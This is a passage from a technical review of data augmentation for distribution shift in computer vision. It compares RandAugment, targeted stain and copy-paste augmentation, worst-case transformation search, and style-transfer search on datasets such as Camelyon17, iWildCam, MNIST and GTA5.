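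Robey and colleagues proposed replacing such operations with a learned transformation. In Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), the transformation for Camelyon17 is an image-to-image network trained on slides from the training hospitals. This approach doesn't require anyone to know how dyes absorb light, but the network can learn only the kinds of variation found in those slides.

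Stain colour jitter requires more knowledge and suits fewer kinds of images. The table M covers hematoxylin, eosin and a brown dye called DAB. Slightly changing the amounts of these dyes is harmless on a Camelyon17 slide, but on an immunohistochemistry slide it could alter the brown that the diagnosis depends on.

### Pretrained networks and unlabelled images

Targeted augmentation adds much less to a large pretrained network. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a vision transformer that had learned from images and their captions, with and without it:

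| Dataset and augmentation | In-distribution (%) | Out-of-distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, none | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| Camelyon17, stain colour jitter | 99.4 | 97.1 |
| iWildCam, none | 55.6 | 43.5 |
| iWildCam, copy-paste | 56.6 | 45.5 |

Targeted augmentation raised CLIP's accuracy at the new hospital by 1.1 points, compared with 25.3 for the DenseNet trained from scratch. CLIP's gain still removed more than a quarter of its remaining errors there, although its accuracy at the familiar hospitals didn't rise. On iWildCam, CLIP gained 2.0 points, compared with 6.3 for the smaller network. CLIP without augmentation did better on both datasets than the smaller networks did with targeted augmentation. RandAugment helped those smaller networks less than targeted augmentation did, so it would probably add little to CLIP on these datasets, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

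In *D-GAP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to get the benefit of targeted augmentation without expert knowledge. Like *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025), D-GAP alters both an image's pixels and the wave patterns that make it up. It blends training images with unlabelled images from the new domain, most strongly at the frequencies the network is most sensitive to.

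D-GAP reached a macro F1 of 36.8% on new iWildCam cameras and an accuracy of 96.4% at the new Camelyon17 hospital. RandAugment was among the general-purpose methods compared, the best of which reached 34.7% and 92.2%. The comparison is uneven because D-GAP uses images from the new cameras and hospital, while RandAugment only edits the training images. Pretraining also accounts for much of the accuracy on Camelyon17, where D-GAP's network scored 91.4% without its augmentation.

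More informative for RandAugment is a measure called connectivity, which Wang and colleagues use to describe how closely augmentation links two groups of images. Let α be the connectivity between images of the same class from different domains, and γ the connectivity between images that differ in both class and domain. Earlier research had found that a higher ratio α/γ goes with higher accuracy in new domains. On iWildCam, Wang and colleagues measured these values:

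| Augmentation | γ | α/γ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.021 | 0.33 |
| RandAugment | 0.130 | 1.72 |
| Copy-paste | 0.063 | 4.03 |
| D-GAP | 0.051 | 4.16 |

RandAugment raised the ratio about fivefold, which suggests that it reduces differences between cameras as well as discouraging memorization. But it also raised γ about sixfold, twice as much as copy-paste did. Its operations made photographs of the same species from different cameras more alike, but they also made photographs of different species more alike.

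## Choosing or searching for a policy with the shift in mind

A search keeps the policies that score best on its reward, so it prepares a network for a new camera or hospital only if the reward reflects that kind of change. AutoAugment's reward is accuracy on validation images from the training distribution, which is a weak indicator of accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital. Researchers have also tried rewarding either accuracy on a held-out domain, such as a hospital that contributed no training images, or accuracy under the most damaging transformations an algorithm can find.

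### What each reward measures

Let f be a network trained with some policy, and A(f, D) its accuracy on a set of labelled images D. The three rewards are then

- clean accuracy: A(f, D_val)
- held-out-domain accuracy: A(f, D_new)
- worst-case accuracy: min over T of A(f, T(D))

where D_val comes from the training domains, D_new comes from a different domain, and T is a sequence of operations that the program applies to every image in D.

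| Reward | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | held-out images from the training domains | favours cues that work only in those domains |
| Held-out-domain accuracy | labelled images from at least one further domain, plus another for a fair test | fits the peculiarities of the validation domain |
| Worst-case accuracy | training images and a list of operations | favours operations that destroy the object, and ignores shifts outside the list |

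When choosing a policy for shifted data, the images used to score it matter more than the search algorithm. *Automatic Data Augmentation Learning using Bilevel Optimization for Histopathological Images* (2023), for example, uses the gradient of the validation loss to update the augmentation settings at every training step. This takes less computation than AutoAugment's search, but if the validation slides come from the training hospitals, the gradient still does not push the network to ignore those hospitals' stain.

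A held-out domain addresses this problem but gives a noisy score. With RandAugment, single Camelyon17 runs typically differ from their average by about 8 points at the test hospital. If scores at a validation hospital vary as much, detecting a true 5-point difference between two policies takes about 20 training runs of each, which brings the standard error of the difference down to 8 × √(2/20) ≈ 2.5 points. More runs can't correct for using only one validation hospital, whose stain may happen to suit one of the policies.

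The worst-case reward requires no second domain, but the most damaging transformation is often one that removes the object. If the list of transformations included TrivialAugment's 32-pixel shift, a search on CIFAR-10 could push every image out of the frame.

### Validation images from familiar and new domains

Wiles and colleagues checked whether validation images from a new domain lead to better choices of settings. For each method, they trained networks with a range of settings and kept the network with the highest validation accuracy. In their main tests on unseen hospitals and cameras, the validation images came from domains in neither the training set nor the test set. They then repeated the selection with validation images from the training domains.

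Out-of-distribution validation gave slightly higher accuracy at the test hospital on Camelyon17, but in-distribution validation gave the best result on iWildCam. The ranking of the methods stayed similar on both datasets.

This is only weak evidence about policy search because Wiles and colleagues fixed the RandAugment and AutoAugment policies in advance and used the validation images to choose between versions of a network trained with the same policy. The validation set should matter more when the candidate policies differ in whether they remove a misleading cue. On iWildCam, for example, copy-paste with backgrounds from every camera beat RandAugment only on new cameras.

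### Searching for the most damaging transformations

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, used the worst-case reward. Adversarial AutoAugment also favours difficult images, but they searched for a single sequence of operations that lowers accuracy across a whole set of images. The search needs only the network's outputs, so it works even when the network's weights are secret.

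Volpi and Murino's list has ten operations: AutoContrast, Sharpness, Brightness, Color, Contrast, Solarize, conversion to greyscale, and separate adjustments of red, green and blue. Counting each magnitude separately, there are 211 options per step, which gives about 9.4 million (211³) sequences of three operations and about 420 billion sequences of five. They try to keep the labels correct by using only operations that don't move or cover anything in the image.

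Their simpler algorithm tries random sequences and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. The other is an evolutionary search:

1. Draw ten random sequences and measure the network's accuracy under each.
2. Select parents with probability proportional to 1/accuracy. A sequence that reduces accuracy to 20% is four times as likely to be selected as one that leaves it at 80%.
3. Cut pairs of parents at the same random position and swap the pieces.
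4. Replace each operation with a random one with probability 0.1.
5. Measure accuracy under the new sequences and return to step 2.

An ordinary network trained on MNIST had 99.3% accuracy on unaltered digits. Random search over 10,000 sequences found one that reduced this to 16.0% on average, and the best of six evolutionary runs with 1,000 measurements each reduced it to 12.2%. Guessing gives about 10%. The evolutionary search was also faster. After about 310 measurements, it had reduced accuracy below a level that fewer than one in a thousand random sequences reach.

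Volpi and Murino then used the search during training:

```
policy = [no change]
repeat 100 times:
    train for a while, applying a random entry of the policy to each image
    T = the most damaging sequence that the search finds on some training images
    add T to the policy
continue training until the loss is low enough
```

The random search takes only 100 measurements and the evolutionary search only 110. The policy grows to 101 entries, each chosen because the network could not yet handle it. For comparison, Volpi and Murino also trained networks on sequences drawn uniformly from the full set, in effect a random policy with the same operations. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six runs for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10.

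| Training set and test images | Standard training | Random policy | Policy from random search | Policy from evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| MNIST, worst sequence from evolutionary search | 12.2 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| MNIST, tested on SVHN | 36.5 | 39.5 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| MNIST, tested on synthetic digits | 47.7 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
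| MNIST, tested on MNIST-M | 59.0 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| MNIST, tested on USPS | 81.2 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 94.6 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, worst sequence from evolutionary search | 56.5 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 46.6 | 50.3 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

The rows for other datasets are the most informative, because the worst-sequence tests use the same operations as training. On SVHN and MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), both searched policies beat the random one by six to nine points. These differences are several times their standard errors and much larger than any difference between searched and random policies on CIFAR-10's ordinary test set.

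A likely reason is that the network already classifies images correctly after most random sequences of operations. Many of the training images a random policy produces therefore improve the network little, whereas the search keeps adding sequences that still cause errors. The operations also suit the shift, because MNIST digits are white on black while those in SVHN and MNIST-M come in many colours. A policy made of colour operations is therefore close to targeted augmentation. On USPS, where the digits differ from MNIST's mainly in shape, search added at most 0.8 points.

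The CIFAR-10 comparison is less fair. Volpi and Murino trained the standard and random-policy networks for 200 epochs and the searched-policy networks for at least 500, with five after each of 100 searches. Longer training often helps with strong augmentation and could account for much of the lead. On CIFAR-10.1, the policy from random search raised accuracy by 1.4 points over standard training. Its higher clean accuracy predicts about 0.6 points of that gain, and the remaining 0.8 points correspond to about 16 photographs.

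The searched policies also had only a small lead over the random one on CamVid, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. The worst five-operation sequences reduced an ordinary network's pixel accuracy from 86.2% to 31.1%. Under the worst sequences found for each network, accuracy was 81.1% with the random policy and 82.4% and 82.2% with the searched ones. All three policies lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about one point.

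An experiment with a face detector shows how the reward can go wrong even with colour operations. The detector found 87.8% of faces in unaltered photographs of celebrities but only 17.4% under the worst five-operation sequences. It tended to fail when features such as the nose were no longer clearly visible, Volpi and Murino observed, so some of those images may no longer contain enough of a face to detect. Volpi and Murino left a proper test of whether an image keeps its content to future work.

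### Tuning RandAugment on other hospitals

In *Tailoring automated data augmentation to H&E-stained histopathology*, Faryna, van der Laak and Litjens (2021) tuned RandAugment using accuracy on held-out hospitals as the reward. They used 50 slides from the five Camelyon17 hospitals, cut into about 1.5 million patches. They always trained the network on slides from the same hospital, validated it on two other hospitals plus a sample from the training hospital, and tested it on the remaining two. They ran all six possible splits of the four non-training hospitals.

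They changed RandAugment in two ways:

- They left out Posterize, Solarize and Invert, which make tissue look unrealistic, and added two colour operations. One shifts the estimated amounts of dye, much like stain colour jitter, and the other shifts hue, saturation and brightness. The list again has 14 operations.
- They drew a new magnitude between 0 and m for every operation, instead of using m itself each time. A grid search over m and the number of operations n led to n = 3 and m = 5, on a scale up to 15.

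They compared this with no augmentation and with a combination of operations that van der Laak, Litjens and others had tuned by hand in an earlier study. They measured AUC, the probability that the network gives a random tumour patch a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The validation column below shows the average of the scores they list for the four hospitals not used in training.

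| Augmentation | AUC, validation hospitals | AUC, test hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.569 | 0.450 |
| Adapted RandAugment, constant magnitude | 0.957 | 0.942 |
| Hand-tuned | 0.963 | 0.958 |
| Adapted RandAugment, random magnitude | 0.966 | 0.964 |

Without augmentation, AUC at one test hospital was 0.108, so the network usually ranked healthy patches above tumours. It had probably learned a colour cue that was reversed at that hospital. Correcting the stain of each slide before classification gave an average AUC of 0.893 without any augmentation.

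The adapted policy's lead over hand-tuning is statistically significant but small. It was ahead at three of the four hospitals and behind at the fourth, with an AUC of 0.954 compared with 0.970. Faryna and colleagues suggest that hand-tuning did better there because it also included noise and elastic distortion. Drawing the magnitude at random made a larger difference, raising average AUC from 0.942 to 0.964. That agrees with TrivialAugment's results on CIFAR-100, where mixing weak and strong distortions also beat always using full strength.

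These results also show how far a score from held-out hospitals can overstate accuracy elsewhere. Each of the four hospitals was used three times for validation and three times for testing, so both columns cover the same hospitals. AUC was 0.015 lower in testing than in validation with the constant magnitude, but only 0.002 lower with random magnitudes. Part of the drop arises because Faryna and colleagues also used the validation images to choose which version of each network to keep, and this applies to the hand-tuned policy too. The test scores may also be slightly high, because the paper gives only one best setting. If that setting was used in all six divisions, it was chosen partly from images that came from each test hospital when that hospital was used for validation in another division.

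The experiment doesn't show whether search beats random choice under a natural shift, because both versions of RandAugment are random policies with two tuned numbers, and Faryna and colleagues didn't test a searched policy such as AutoAugment's. They describe the added colour operations as essential, but they didn't test the original list of operations, so it's also unknown how much the added ones contribute.

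*Automatic data augmentation to improve generalization of deep learning* (Faryna, van der Laak and Litjens, 2024) later made a larger comparison of four automatic augmentation methods from general computer vision, across 25 medical centres and two tasks. In detecting tumours in lymph nodes, most of the automatic methods performed about as well as the best manual augmentation. In classifying types of breast cancer tissue, the best automatic method was significantly better than manual augmentation. Automatic tuning therefore seems able to replace hand-tuning for stained tissue. Whether a large search beats uniform random draws is a separate question.

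Knowledge of the stain still seems valuable however people choose the settings. *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (2024) compared 30 methods on three tasks in 7,560 training runs. Stain augmentation and self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from unlabelled images, consistently did best. *BucketAugment*, a paper on abdominal CT scans, similarly questions how well automatic augmentation carries over to medical images, because researchers developed it mainly on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

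### Filtering out extreme images

Stronger random distortions are more likely to cover an unfamiliar domain, but they also ruin more training images. TrivialAugment does not filter out the ruined images. *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (2023) widens the range of random magnitudes and filters out altered images that could harm training. This removes the need to find one limit that is safe for every image. The same rotation or colour change may hide a small, dark animal but be harmless for a large, bright one.

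Atzori (2023), in *Data-driven color augmentation for H&E stained images in computational pathology*, applies a similar filter to tissue slides. The filter compares each altered image's colours with a database of more than two million colour variations from public and private collections, and discards the image if its colours aren't realistic. Atzori tested the filter on colon and prostate cancer, combining it with several kinds of colour augmentation and comparing it with 11 other ways of handling colour differences. The filter substantially improved classification of slides from unseen datasets.

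The database takes the place of a held-out hospital, since it shows which colours occur in practice without requiring labels for the new hospital's slides. But if a new scanner produces colours that no collection contains, the filter will reject training images that resemble them, which limits what the network can learn.

### A search that rewards realistic appearance

In *Multi-Objective Optimization for Synthetic-to-Real Style Transfer*, Chigot, Oberlin and colleagues (2026) searched for ways to make scenes from the video game GTA5 look like real streets. The game labels every pixel automatically, while labelling one real photograph by hand can take about 90 minutes. Networks trained on the game's images do worse on real ones, especially at night or in bad weather.

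The search optimizes style transfer by looking for one fixed sequence of operations that converts the training set once, before training begins, whereas the usual augmentation policy draws new distortions for each image. The nine operations include six simple edits, such as darkening and sharpening, and three methods that copy the style of a reference photograph. One of these, ControlNet, generates a new picture that follows the outlines and labels of the original. Each operation may appear at most once and a sequence need not use all nine, so there are 986,410 possible sequences.

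Training a network for each candidate would have taken far too long. Chigot and colleagues used two substitute rewards, measured on only five images:

- DISTS compares the altered image with the original. A low value means that the structure of the scene has survived, so the labels should still fit.
- DreamSim compares the altered image with a real photograph taken in the target conditions. A low value means that the two look alike.

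The search keeps a sequence if no other sequence is better on both measures. An evolutionary algorithm evaluated about 400 sequences in 13 hours and found a range of compromises between the two measures. Chigot and colleagues picked five of these sequences, converted 1,250 images with each, and trained networks on the results. The last two columns give mean intersection over union in percent, which measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones, on ACDC (fog, night, rain and snow) and Cityscapes (clear days).

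| Training images | DISTS | DreamSim | ACDC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered game images | 0.000 | 0.558 | 36.6 | 50.6 |
| Sequence 1, sharpening only | 0.040 | 0.560 | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Sequence 2 | 0.148 | 0.524 | 39.4 | 51.5 |
| Sequence 3 | 0.225 | 0.384 | 39.8 | 50.7 |
| Sequence 4 | 0.278 | 0.347 | 40.3 | 51.4 |
| Sequence 5 | 0.303 | 0.318 | 38.7 | 50.1 |
| ControlNet alone | 0.267 | 0.465 | 42.4 | 52.1 |

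All five sequences improved on the game images in bad conditions, but ControlNet by itself did better than any of them. The search could have returned ControlNet by itself, but didn't because sequence 3 scores higher on both rewards: it preserves more structure and looks more like the target photographs. Sequence 5 has the most realistic style of all but did worse than sequences 2, 3 and 4.

The search therefore scored well on the measures it used, but Chigot and colleagues conclude that DISTS and DreamSim are not reliable substitutes for segmentation accuracy. They suggest that ControlNet succeeded because the content of its images stays close to the target domain, even though their textures and lighting are less convincing. For future searches, they propose three objectives: DreamSim for style, an estimate of segmentation accuracy that takes little compute, and computing time.
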